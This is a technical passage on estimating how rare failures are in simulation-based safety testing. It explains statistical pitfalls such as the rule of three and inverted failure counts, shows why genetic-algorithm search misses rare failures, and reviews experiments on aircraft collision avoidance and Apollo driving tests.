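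Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend using real prior knowledge. In their example, none of 167 patients has a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for X-rays, while the old agent causes serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new risk, twelve times the old one. But at the old risk, 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time. If doctors expect the new risk to be like the old one and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as high, the average estimate of the risk after including the data is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%. A sceptic can reasonably object that most of this answer comes from the doctors' expectations.

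Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious limit can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. A newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after the test had given about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate was zero, the child certainly had the disorder. With a prior that drew on expert advice, the false-positive rate averaged one in 14,000 and the chance of the disorder was 5.3%. With the rule-of-three limit, the chance was 1.8%, the lowest of the three results.

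### What inversion and selection do to the number

Even when k isn't zero, inverting it distorts the result. Suppose the true 1/p is 2,500 and each test has 10,000 runs, which produce four failures on average. A test with three failures gives a D of 3,333, which is 833 too high, while a test with five gives 2,000, which is only 500 too low. Across all tests with at least one failure, D averages about 32% too high.

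For rarer failures, D errs on the low side instead. It can never exceed N, so if the true 1/p is 100,000, every test of 10,000 runs gives either no value or one at least ten times too low.

Wei, He and Tong (2020), in *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion*, compare ways of avoiding the undefined value. One is to use (N + 1)/(k + 1), which has an average of

[1 − (1 − p)^(N+1)] / p

The expected value of (N + 1)/(k + 1) is always below 1/p. The shortfall is about 2% when Np is 4, 37% when Np is 1 and 90% when Np is 0.1. Adding a constant smaller than 1 can remove the bias, but the right constant depends on p, which the testers are trying to find. For the descent, the formula gives 10,001, and it would give the same value if the true difficulty were ten million.

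Calculating D only for the failures that testers have seen adds a further error. Suppose the avoidance system has 100 failure types, each with a p of one in a million. In 10,000 runs, testers will see one failure on average, and they will give its type a D of 10,000, which is a hundred times too low. They will record nothing for the other 99 types, whose counts of zero would have balanced the error.

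In the structural-engineering experiment in *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability*, 1/p was about 67,000. With 4,000 samples, only one of 30 repetitions had a failure, and it would give a D of 4,000, about 17 times too low. Many repetitions with larger budgets had no failures either, including 70% of those with 16,000 samples, 30% with 64,000 and 23% with 128,000.

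Exact intervals don't correct for choosing a failure type because it occurred. If a failure has a probability of one in a million per run, 99% of 10,000-run tests will record no failures and give an interval that contains the true difficulty of one million. Nearly all the rest will record one failure and give an interval from 1,800 to 395,000, which is too low. The 95% guarantee applies to a failure type that the testers named in advance, like the descent. If they defined the overtaking type only after seeing it happen, its interval tends to understate the difficulty. They can correct this by running a fresh batch and counting only the new failures.

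### How many runs are enough?

The standard error of ln D is about 1/√k, so a 95% interval extends by a factor of about e^(1.96/√k) on either side. To keep D within a factor F of the truth, the test therefore needs about

k = (1.96 / ln F)²

failures. This gives 423 failures for 10% (F = 1.1), 56 for 30% (F = 1.3) and 8 for a factor of two. The exact interval is wider on the high side and needs about 440, 64 and 12. Multiplying by 1/p gives the number of runs:

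| Precision of D | Failures needed | Runs if 1/p is 500 | Runs if 1/p is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | about 440 | 220,000 | 4.4 million |
| Within 30% | about 64 | 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Within a factor of two | about 12 | 6,000 | 120,000 |

The earlier rule of thumb called for a million runs for the overtaking failure. That many runs would produce about 100 failures and a standard error of 10%, and the estimate would fall within 10% of the true value only about two-thirds of the time. McGrath and Burke recommend a margin between 10% and 50% around p. When p is one in 10,000, their formula requires 3.8 million samples for a 10% margin and 150,000 for a 50% margin. For most failures in a safety test, an estimate within a factor of two is probably accurate enough, since difficulties range over many powers of ten.

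All these figures require a guess at p before the test begins, and if the guess is too high, the test will end with too few failures. Testers can avoid guessing by running until they have seen a fixed number of failures, which is called inverse binomial sampling. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews intervals for this method that guarantee a chosen relative precision at a stated confidence, whatever the value of p. The method also removes the distortion from inverting k. The waits for k failures average 1/p each, so the total number of runs divided by k averages exactly 1/p. But testers can't know in advance when the test will end. For a failure with a difficulty of ten million, waiting for 12 failures would take about 120 million runs.

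Testers should choose the stopping rule before they start, because stopping whenever D looks reassuring leaves them without a valid interval. Structural engineers, for example, often stop when the estimated relative error reaches 5%, which takes about 400 failures. Wu and Kawai caution that such rules can end testing too early if the first results are misleading.

### Why counts from a guided search don't fit the formula

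Every calculation so far assumes that the runs are independent and that each setting comes from the sampling distribution. A guided search breaks both assumptions. The search that found near-collisions in 300 of 1,000 runs would have a "D" of 3.3, although the true 1/p was a million. Its 300 failures might also be small variations on one early discovery, which would make the relative error of 1/√300, or 6%, meaningless. Importance sampling can correct for drawing from the wrong distribution, but only if the probability of drawing each setting is known, and a genetic algorithm's log usually doesn't include those probabilities.

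Fuzzing researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of a program and mutate them further, so what they try next depends on what they have already found. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the test. A single ratio k/N mixes early runs that had little chance of finding the bug with later ones that had much more. They propose estimators designed for this. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, includes an example in which the bias was obvious in a fuzzer's estimate of how much of a program's behaviour it had covered, though it shrank over the first 48 hours. More recently, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of the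 maximum coverage a fuzzer could reach.

The rule of three fails for the same reason. If a guided search spends nearly all of its 10,000 runs on head-on approaches, it may hardly have tried any descents, so their absence from its failure log doesn't show that their difficulty is above 3,300.

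## Why does a genetic algorithm miss rare events?

Genetic algorithms often concentrate their runs on one kind of encounter. They can reach a rare failure in far fewer runs than random search if the scores of earlier runs point towards it. But if the score is flat, misleading or noisy, or if a more frequent failure turns up first, the algorithm may use all its runs searching elsewhere.

### The algorithm step by step

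*Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) describes the usual genetic algorithm for test generation, which begins by encoding each setting as a list of numbers. For an aircraft encounter, the list might contain the two speeds, the approach angle, the height difference and the sensor errors. If a failure depends on something missing from the list, such as a gust of wind, the search can't steer towards it.

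The encoding also determines which settings are neighbours. Humeniuk and Khomh tested a lane-keeping car and a drone that had to fly 50 metres while staying at least 1.5 metres from every obstacle. They trained a neural network to compress test scenarios into a smoother set of numbers, then ran the genetic algorithm on those numbers. Their method found 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as the methods they compared it with. But they trained the network on scenarios that were already challenging, and nobody has such examples for a failure type that has never appeared.

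Next, the generator draws an initial population, say 100 random settings. If p is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1%

The simulator runs each setting once, and the fitness function gives it a score. A lower score means closer to failure. The algorithm then chooses parents. In tournament selection, a common method, it picks two settings at random and keeps the one with the lower score. A failing setting would win nearly every tournament, but 99% of first generations don't contain a failing setting.

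Crossover builds a child by taking some numbers from one parent and the rest from the other. This can create a rare combination, for example if one parent has a fast left-side crossing and the other has misleading sensor errors, but it can also break one up. If a failure depends on six numbers and each comes from either parent with equal probability, a child of one failing parent and one unrelated passing parent has only a 1 in 64 chance of inheriting all six from the failing parent.

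Mutation changes some of the child's numbers slightly. The earlier failure occurs only at approach angles between 88 and 90 degrees. If mutation adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a parent at 80 degrees has about a 5% chance of producing a child in that range, compared with 0.6% for a random draw from the full circle. This helps only if selection has kept the parent at 80 degrees, which it does reliably only if that setting scored better than the rest.

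Finally, the algorithm pools parents and children, keeps the best 100 and repeats the cycle. It stops after a fixed number of generations or when the best score stops improving. The second rule can end the search too early to find a rare failure. If the best score doesn't improve for 20 generations, the search stops after about 2,000 runs, and even 2,000 random runs would have only an 18% chance of producing the failure.

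### A pass/fail score is flat almost everywhere

Suppose the score is 0 for a failure and 1 for a pass. Until the algorithm finds a failure, every setting it tries scores 1, so it picks parents and survivors at random.

A genetic algorithm can do worse than random search when its new settings are altered copies of old ones that passed, because closely related settings tend to pass or fail together. If mutation and crossover leave the sampling distribution unchanged, each run has an average failure chance of one in 10,000, so 10,000 runs produce one failure on average. But if failures come in families of 20 near-copies, the chance of finding any is about one in 20, compared with 63% for random search.

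Flat scores are common in software testing. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) examined 7,029 branches in Java programs, the points where a program takes one of two paths. A test generator searches for inputs that send the program down a chosen path. The scores were mostly flat, partly because true-or-false conditions don't show how close an input came to changing the outcome. Tests of whole systems had more flat areas and less information to guide a search than tests of single components.

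Other guided methods fail on such scores too. In *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, Vořechovský (2022) tried several on a problem with two inputs, seven separate areas of high failure probability and a p of about 0.0026. With numerical scores and a few thousand runs, the better methods found all seven areas and estimated p accurately. With only pass or fail results, they failed completely. Plain random sampling still worked, since it only counts failures.

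The usual remedy is a smoother score, such as the aircraft score based on separation. Each rule needs its own score, which is easy to design for a minimum distance and much harder for a rule such as "the software must not freeze". A smooth score can also have flat stretches, where changing the setting barely changes the result. *SHIFT* (2026) finds the edges of a flat stretch, compresses it in a transformed version of the search space, and restarts the search outside it. This method improved simple hill-climbing on artificial and real programs. But it needs a slope somewhere to climb, so it wouldn't help with a small failing region surrounded by settings that all score the same.

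### A distance score can lead away from the failure

A smooth score can slope the wrong way. Vořechovský gives an example, the "black swan" function, which has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Both follow independent standard normal distributions, so values near 0 are common and values above 5 are extremely rare. The score is

g = 5 − x₁ if x₁ ≤ 2
g = 5 − x₂ if x₁ > 2

and the system fails when g is below zero. That requires x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 5 together, because the first line never goes below 3. The probability of failure is the product of two tail probabilities:

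p = 0.0228 × 0.000000287 ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁹

Random search would need about 153 million runs on average. A search that follows the score starts well and then runs into trouble:

| x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 2.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.1 | 5.1 | −0.1 (failure) |

Selection favours higher values of x₁ until the population gathers just below 2. Every failure lies beyond the line x₁ = 2, but when a child crosses it with an ordinary x₂, its score jumps from about 3 back to about 5 and selection removes it. Below the line, x₂ has no effect on the score, so selection never pushes x₂ upwards.

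The search can sometimes escape the trap. A setting with both inputs above 2 scores below 3, which is better than any setting on the near side of the line. Once the population contains one, raising x₂ improves the score all the way to failure. About one random draw in 1,900 has both inputs above 2, so an initial population of 100 contains such a setting 5% of the time, and a population of 6,000 does about 95% of the time. Restarting with new random populations of 100 can also work, but it takes about 20 restarts on average, or 100,000 runs if each search lasts 50 generations. In a long search, x₂ may also drift above 2 by chance.

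These remedies take far fewer than 153 million runs, but the number they need rises steeply with the width of the misleading stretch. If the line were at x₁ = 4 instead of 2, a setting would need both inputs above 4 to beat the near side, and only one random draw in a billion has that. Testers wouldn't know whether there was a line or where it was, so they couldn't tell how many restarts were enough.

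In another of Vořechovský's examples, the search finds a failure, but an unimportant one. The region that contributes nearly all of the failure probability, about 1.1 in 100,000, lies behind a "high peak" in the score. Searches that follow the slope go around the peak and reach a different failing region farther out. An estimate based on that region gives p as about 7 in 100 million, about 150 times too low. This is arguably more dangerous than finding nothing, because the testers have a real failure to study and no obvious reason to keep looking.

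Two scores can agree on every failure and still guide the search differently. The aircraft score subtracts the 500-foot horizontal and 100-foot vertical limits from the two separations and keeps the larger result. An equally valid score divides by the limits, keeps the larger result, and counts anything below 1 as a failure. Suppose two aircraft come closest at 700 feet horizontally and 60 feet vertically in one encounter, and at 450 and 250 feet in another. Subtraction gives 200 and 150, so the second encounter looks closer to failure. Division gives 1.4 and 2.5, so the first looks closer. Running the search with both scores is a sensible precaution, though it doubles the number of runs.

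### One run can be too few to judge a setting

In a random simulator, a setting that fails in 5% of its runs passes a single evaluation 95% of the time. If the score is only pass or fail, the algorithm cannot distinguish a passing run of this setting from a run of a harmless one, and will probably discard the setting. A distance score helps if the passing runs are near-misses, but not if the setting either fails badly or passes comfortably.

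A genetic algorithm can also overrate a setting. An ordinary setting that fails once in 1,000 runs may happen to fail on its only evaluation. The algorithm then stores the score, ranks the setting first and breeds from it for generations, even though its children are no more likely to fail than many other settings.

*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) describes a CARLA scenario in which a car under test met another car at a four-way junction. In different repetitions, it drove through safely, hit the other car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then pushed through, causing several collisions. A search that ran the scenario once could have scored it as safe or as one of the worst it had tried. The elevator dispatcher that Valle and colleagues studied uses a genetic algorithm as its randomized optimizer,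 so a genetic search for the dispatcher's failures would use one randomized search to test another.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the effect on scores by running each random test ten times. They used two simulators and several driving systems in five test setups. Depending on the setup and the rule, between 1% and 74% of the tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In 12 of the 17 combinations of setup and score, at least one test's score varied over the entire range of scores in its ten runs.

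Running each setting several times and keeping the worst result can find more failures, but it takes much more simulation time. Amini and colleagues compared this with running each test once, and the repeated version found between 12 and 888 more failures. One run took between 1 and 12 minutes, and in the setup where it took 5.6 minutes, running 1,000 tests ten times each required about 39 days of simulation. If a setting fails 5% of the time, testers would need to run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. A search that tries 5,000 settings would then need 295,000 runs.

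The extra failures also don't show that repetition is a good use of runs in random testing. Running one random setting ten times produces as many failing runs on average as running ten random settings once each, and the ten settings are at least as likely to reveal different failures. Repetition is easier to justify in a genetic algorithm, where a wrong score affects everything bred afterwards. Amini and colleagues reduced the number of repeated runs by training classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's score would vary, so the search can repeat only the tests predicted to vary.

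Theory suggests that repeated evaluation can make a search less robust to noise. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) analyses a very simple algorithm that keeps one string of ones and zeros, mutates it, and replaces it with the child if the child scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a bit just before scoring. If the algorithm rescores the parent at every comparison, an unlucky flip can make a good parent score poorly, so a worse child replaces it. For a string of length n, the known guarantee of a reasonable running time then holds only for noise rates up to the order of (log n)/n².

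If the algorithm scores each string once and keeps the result, it copes with far more noise. Antipov and Doerr prove that when a flip occurs with probability q, and each mutation changes one bit, the expected number of steps is at most

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

For a string of length 100, this is 10,000 steps without noise and about 60,000 when noise affects half the evaluations. The algorithm recovers from a misleadingly good score by producing a child whose true score is that good.

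This is good evidence against automatically repeating every evaluation, but the benchmark is very different from a rare failure. Each additional leading one improves the score, so even a noisy evaluation usually gives some information about the string's quality. With a pass/fail score, one pass gives almost no information about whether a setting fails 5% of the time or never. Repetition therefore seems most useful when there are no informative near-misses.

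Larger groups of offspring are another remedy. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that on standard benchmarks they can make a search robust to noise without increasing its running time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead runs each test on two simulators and looks for tests that get similarly bad scores on both. This keeps the search from breeding failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it requires at least twice as many simulations and may discard a real failure that only the more accurate simulator can reproduce.

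### Frequent failures crowd out rare ones

Even with a perfect score and a deterministic simulator, selection reduces variety. Suppose one setting in a population of 100 is the best, and each generation chooses parents by tournaments of two. If that setting survives the early rounds, its copies and close relatives will make up nearly half the population after six generations and more than 99% after nine, ignoring new variation from mutation and crossover. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016) describes this loss of diversity as premature convergence.

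The four failure types from the two-aircraft test show why this affects rare failures in particular. A head-on near-collision, with a difficulty degree of 50, appears in 87% of initial populations of 100. An overtaking failure, with a difficulty degree of 10,000, appears in 1%. In most searches, head-on failures therefore take over the population before an overtaking failure has a realistic chance to appear. The log may then contain hundreds of near-collisions that are all small variations on a head-on approach. If an overtaking failure does appear but only just breaks the separation rule, it scores worse than a head-on collision, and selection removes it even though it is the more valuable discovery.

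Mutation can in principle restore what selection has removed, but it becomes very slow when several parts of a setting must change together. Suppose a setting has 50 bits, and mutation flips each with probability 1/50. Flipping one particular bit and no others takes about 130 attempts on average. Flipping two particular bits takes about 6,600, and flipping four takes about 16 million. If every partial change scores worse, the search has to make all the necessary flips in a single mutation.

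The standard benchmark TwoMax isolates the problem. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) defines a string's score as the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two best solutions, all ones and all zeros, are equally good and differ in every bit. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) shows that the group of strings approaching one solution displaces the other group soon after the search begins. Researchers had assumed, as a worst case, that this would happen only after the population had nearly reached both solutions. The two groups start out equal in TwoMax, but a rare failure type starts with few members or none, so the search should be more likely to miss it.

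One remedy in that paper is to let poorly ranked members reproduce more often, which gives a group on the lower hill more chances to escape. This requires a population roughly proportional to the length of the string. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) tested another remedy, clearing, which limits how many similar members can keep their scores. The basic algorithm converged on one TwoMax peak. Clearing kept members near both peaks, but it converged more slowly and didn't reach the exact top of either, so it may miss a failure that occupies a tiny region.

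### Searching with several scores at once

Many test generators use more than one score. In an automated parking test, for example, one score might measure how close the car came to a pedestrian and another how fast it was moving at the time. One test dominates another if it is at least as bad on both scores and worse on at least one. The tests that no other test dominates form the Pareto front, which a Pareto-based search is designed to find.

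Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that Pareto optimization can't give good coverage of all the failures. Suppose a car passes half a metre from a pedestrian at 2 metres per second in one test, and 20 centimetres away at 2.5 metres per second in another, and both count as failures. The second dominates the first because the car is both closer and faster, so the search will tend to drop the first, even though the two might have quite different causes.

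With two scores, the failing results usually fill an area, such as every combination of "too close" and "too fast", while the Pareto front is at most a curve along the edge of that area. With m scores, the failing results have m dimensions and the front has at most m − 1. Sorokin and colleagues extend this to the inputs. If n inputs describe a test, the failing inputs fill an n-dimensional region, and the inputs that produce the front have at most n − 1 dimensions. The front therefore leaves most of the failing region uncovered, however good the algorithm is.

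The argument has two gaps. The step from scores to inputs can fail when many inputs produce exactly the same best scores, because the optimal inputs can then fill a whole region. The argument also covers only where a search ends up, but testers can use every failure found along the way.

The supporting experiment deals with the second gap by counting all the failures found in any generation. Sorokin and colleagues tested an industrial parking system in a scenario where a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. They varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian started walking. They first ran a grid of 15,625 settings to map the failures. They then gave random search and NSGA-II, a widely used Pareto-based genetic algorithm, 2,000 runs each, and repeated the comparison ten times.

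In one search under the loosest definition of failure, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89. But the 429 lay close together, while the 89 were spread across the failing region. To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues took the distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure that the search had found, and averaged these distances. Lower values are better:

| Definition of failure | Share of grid failing | Random search | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity measures |
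|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 |

The diversity measures gave each test an extra score for being far from earlier tests, and replaced the most dominated settings with random ones in every generation. Averaged over this experiment and a second one on a program that reads handwritten digits, they closed about half of the gap. However, they also made the genetic search slower to find its first failure. Under the strictest definition, the ordinary NSGA-II found one in iteration 3.4 on average, the diversified version in iteration 6.3 and random search in iteration 10. Random search was therefore better for seeing how widely the failures spread, although it took the longest to find one.

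These experiments do not show that random search covers very rare failures well. Its advantage over NSGA-II was statistically significant for the loosest and middle definitions of failure but not for the strictest, where failures made up 0.4% of the grid. In the digit experiment, where random search was clearly better throughout, at least 18% of the reference inputs failed. If the failure probability p were one in 10,000, a search of 2,000 random runs would find no failures 82% of the time, leaving no coverage to measure.

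### When genetic search should succeed

A genetic algorithm should do well when near-misses lie close to failures and score better than settings farther away. Suppose p is one in 10,000, and the failing settings are surrounded by three rings of near-misses that make up one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10 of all settings. If the score improves with each ring inward, and a tenth of a setting's children land one step closer to failure, each stage takes about ten runs. A search that kept only its best setting would reach a failure after about 40 runs on average. A search with a population of 100 might take several hundred runs, still far fewer than 10,000. Subset simulation uses a similar sequence of stages to estimate p.

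Testers can partly check this condition before running the full search by scoring a few hundred random settings, mutating the best 5% and comparing the children's scores with those of fresh random draws. If the children score no better, the scores give selection no useful information, and random search would probably do at least as well.

Passing this check isn't enough, because the black swan function would pass it too. Children of a setting with an x₁ of 1.5 score much better than random draws, even though selecting for a better score moves the search to the wrong side of the line. If the testers already have an example of the failure, perhaps from an earlier version of the software, they can also change an ordinary setting into the failing one in small steps and watch the score. Steady improvement suggests that a genetic algorithm could find similar failures. If the score gets worse before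 it gets better, the search may need a different score or many restarts.

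## What have experiments with genetic search and random sampling found?

In most published comparisons, guided search produced more failing runs than random search. It is much less clear whether guided search also finds rarer failures, because few experimenters measured how rare the failures were.

### Collisions between unmanned aircraft

Evolutionary search, the family of methods that includes genetic algorithms, had an advantage over random search in experiments with simulated unmanned aircraft. In *Safety validation of sense and avoid algorithms using simulation and evolutionary search*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2014) simulated aircraft with software meant to prevent collisions. The parameters that set up each simulation allowed a huge number of possible encounters, and an evolutionary search steered the simulations towards the challenging ones.

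Zou's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms* (2016), began by using a genetic algorithm to test a simple two-dimensional avoidance algorithm. With perfect sensing, the search found collisions that the aircraft could have avoided by turning slightly faster. A second set of tests added noise to the sensor values, which makes a single run a less reliable guide to how dangerous an encounter is.

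The thesis also covers a prototype of ACAS XU, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Zou compared encounters by their accident rates because even an encounter with a high rate can end safely in a single run. Evolutionary search found challenging encounters more effectively than random search. A deterministic method did slightly better than evolutionary search in relatively easy cases but worse in harder ones, especially where the score jumped abruptly between neighbouring settings. "Harder" describes the search problem as a whole, so the result doesn't show how either method's success depends on the frequency of a failure.

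### When mutations are too large

Another air-traffic experiment shows how much a search's results can depend on one setting. Clegg and Alexander's *Searching air sectors for risk* describes ASHiCS, a project that searched simulated air traffic control for dangerous situations. Twenty aircraft enter one sector of airspace over an hour. One of them, cruising at about 33,000 feet, loses cabin pressure and has to descend to 10,000 feet, sometimes through the traffic below. The score combines several measures of risk, including the controller's workload, and higher scores mean more danger.

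Each generation had 100 scenarios. The search made 60 by copying the best 20 from the previous generation and changing the aircraft's entry times. It drew the other 40 at random, so every search contained its own random baseline.

When a mutation could move an entry time by up to 300 seconds, the baseline did about as well as the search. Almost every change to a good scenario made it worse, and nearly as many of the top ten were new random scenarios as mutated ones. Even after hundreds of generations, a random scenario could outscore everything the search had evolved. Clegg and Alexander then cut the limit to 30 seconds. The best score rose gradually to a higher final value, and by the end almost none of the top ten were new random scenarios.

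This is plausible given the speeds and distances involved. The controller has to keep aircraft five nautical miles apart, and an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers that distance in 40 seconds. Changing its entry time by a few seconds can therefore turn a near miss into a closer one. Changing it by 300 seconds moves the aircraft 37.5 nautical miles, and the conflict disappears.

Clegg and Alexander conclude that crossover would also be destructive, since swapping whole streams of traffic between two scenarios changes them even more than mutation does. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. Their evidence on mutation comes from typical searches rather than a statistical comparison, which they estimate would have needed at least 20 overnight searches for each setting.

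A million random scenarios took 165 hours to run. Ten scored above 1,000, which gives a difficulty D (the inverse of frequency) of 100,000. Another 41 scored between 800 and 1,000, so D for scores above 800 is about 20,000. No random scenario scored close to the best ones evolved by the genetic search. The genetic search matched the best random scores after about 15,000 simulations, roughly one sixty-seventh as many.

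This is good evidence that a genetic search can find scenarios with very rare scores when small changes to a scenario produce small changes in risk. But a scenario can score high without a collision, and Clegg and Alexander couldn't tell whether there were many kinds of high-risk scenario or only a few.

They also looked for a simple rule that would let testers narrow the generator by hand. Among high-scoring random scenarios, the score's correlation was only −0.03 with where the aircraft lost pressure and 0.11 with when it entered the sector. These low correlations are weaker evidence against such a rule than they seem, because the analysis left out the safe scenarios, and a factor that separates dangerous scenarios from safe ones may not separate dangerous scenarios from each other.

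### Counting collisions and counting types

In driving tests, counting types of failure instead of failing runs can reverse the ranking of two methods. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The paper's tool, also called AV-Fuzzer, uses a genetic algorithm to choose when nearby vehicles speed up, slow down or change lanes. Throughout a run, it calculates the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop comfortably. The lowest value is the run's score.

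Li and colleagues added two features to the basic algorithm. When it finds a near miss, a local search tries small variations on it. When the score stops improving, the algorithm generates 1,000 random candidates and restarts from the ones whose planned paths differ most from those it has already tried. Comparing planned paths requires no simulation, so choosing where to restart takes almost no computing time.

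The experiments compared AV-Fuzzer with random search and with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to provoke failures. Each method ran for ten hours on a freeway and ten on a city road. A longer comparison ran for 200 hours.

| Method | Safety violations in 20 hours | Violation types in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5 | 2 |
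| AV-Fuzzer | 13 | 5 |

A run took 3.6 minutes on average, so 20 hours allowed about 330 runs. One violation in 330 runs gives a D of about 330, but the exact confidence interval extends from about 60 to 13,000. The base rate is therefore almost unknown, and Li and colleagues don't break it down by type.

AV-Fuzzer found all five of its types of violation in the first 20 hours. In the next 180 hours it found 46 more violations, all variants of the same five types. The rate fell from about one violation every hour and a half to one every four hours. Li and colleagues took the lack of new types as a sign that the search was saturated. Even if it was, Apollo may have had other ways to fail.

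In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AV-Fuzzer on a newer version of Apollo and compared it with two other methods. The first, MOSAT, is a genetic search that uses several scores and can change a whole group of driving actions at once. The second, their own method, starts by looking for conflicts, which are cases where two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. It collects scenarios with many conflicts and alters them to turn the conflicts into collisions.

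All three methods controlled two vehicles near the self-driving car on a straight road. Each search had 1,600 steps, and the researchers averaged the results of three searches:

| Method | Collisions | Collision types | Steps to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| Conflict search | 310 | 11 | 12 |

AV-Fuzzer found about as many collisions as conflict search and more than MOSAT, but it found the fewest types of collision. In 100 consecutive steps that Chen and colleagues examined, most of its collisions were of one type. They attribute this to its distance-based score, which keeps selecting the same near-collision pattern for breeding. AV-Fuzzer still averaged five types over a whole search, probably because its restarts moved it to other parts of the search space.

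AV-Fuzzer found its last new type after about 700 steps on average, and MOSAT found its last after about 800. In one search, the conflict method found three new types in quick succession around step 1,200 by changing one parent scenario in different ways. A team that stopped that search at step 1,000 because it was finding nothing new would have missed them.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Without the first stage, the method found 197 collisions of 7 types. When they also replaced the targeted changes with random ones, it found 123 collisions of 4 types. Looking for conflicts first seems to increase both the number and variety of collisions found, though three searches per method is a small sample.

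Another comparison, on a full city map, tested conflict search against Legend, a tool that uses a language model to turn accident reports into test scenarios. Legend found its first collision after 11 steps on average, compared with 20 for conflict search, but conflict search had found more types of collision by the end (13 against 11). A good starting point seems to help most with finding the first failure.

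The type counts depend on judgement, because the researchers sorted collisions by watching how the vehicles moved. Chen and colleagues describe the types found late as rare, but "rare" here means that the searches took a long time to reach them. The experiments did not include a purely random search, so the frequency of these types under random sampling is unknown, and they could be fairly common.

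### An experiment that found nearly every crash

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, measured the share of all known crash scenarios that each method found. Zhou again tested Apollo, this time following a car that slows down. The ranges of four parameters came from reconstructions of real crashes in China: the speed of each car, the distance between them and the braking of the car in front. Dividing each range into steps gave 60,480 possible scenarios.

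The comparison included random search, a genetic algorithm with a population of 100, and two versions of simulated annealing. Simulated annealing changes one scenario at a time and sometimes accepts a safer one so that it can leave an area it has already explored. Zhou's own version also searches outward from each changed scenario for the nearest untested ones.

| Method | Share of tests that crashed | Share of known crash scenarios found |
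|---|---|---|
| Random search | 4.4% | 25% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 77% |
| Simulated annealing, simpler version | 13.6% | 78% |
| Simulated annealing, fuller version | 23.0% | 97% |

The "known" crash scenarios are those that at least one of the four methods found. This can overstate each method's coverage, because it leaves out any scenario that all four missed. The random results provide a check. If 4.37% of random tests crashed, the full set of 60,480 scenarios should contain about 2,640 that crash. The percentages for the fuller version of simulated annealing, which ran 11,000 tests, imply about 2,615 known crash scenarios, so the four methods together probably found nearly all of them. Some uncertainty remains because the front car's braking varies at random, so borderline scenarios may crash in some runs and not in others.

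Zhou reports 11,000 tests for every method, but by the same arithmetic, the percentages for the other three are consistent only if each had about 15,000. If so, random search tried a quarter of the scenarios and found a quarter of the crashes, as expected. The fuller method would also have done best with fewer tests, so its advantage would be larger than it appears in the table.

None of these failures was rare. A crash has a D of about 23, meaning that about one scenario in 23 ended in one, and all the crashes were rear-end collisions on the same kind of road. The method that found 97% of them thoroughly mapped one large region of failures. A separate failure that occurred in only one of the 60,480 scenarios would barely have changed the percentages.

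In this kind of search, the share of tests that fail also depends on the number of tests run. The genetic algorithm replaced any scenario it had already tested with the nearest untested one, so it could run out of new crashes to find. Only about 2,600 scenarios led to a crash, so the highest possible crash rate over 15,000 tests was about 17%, compared with the genetic algorithm's 13.5%.

### Making a known bug appear more often

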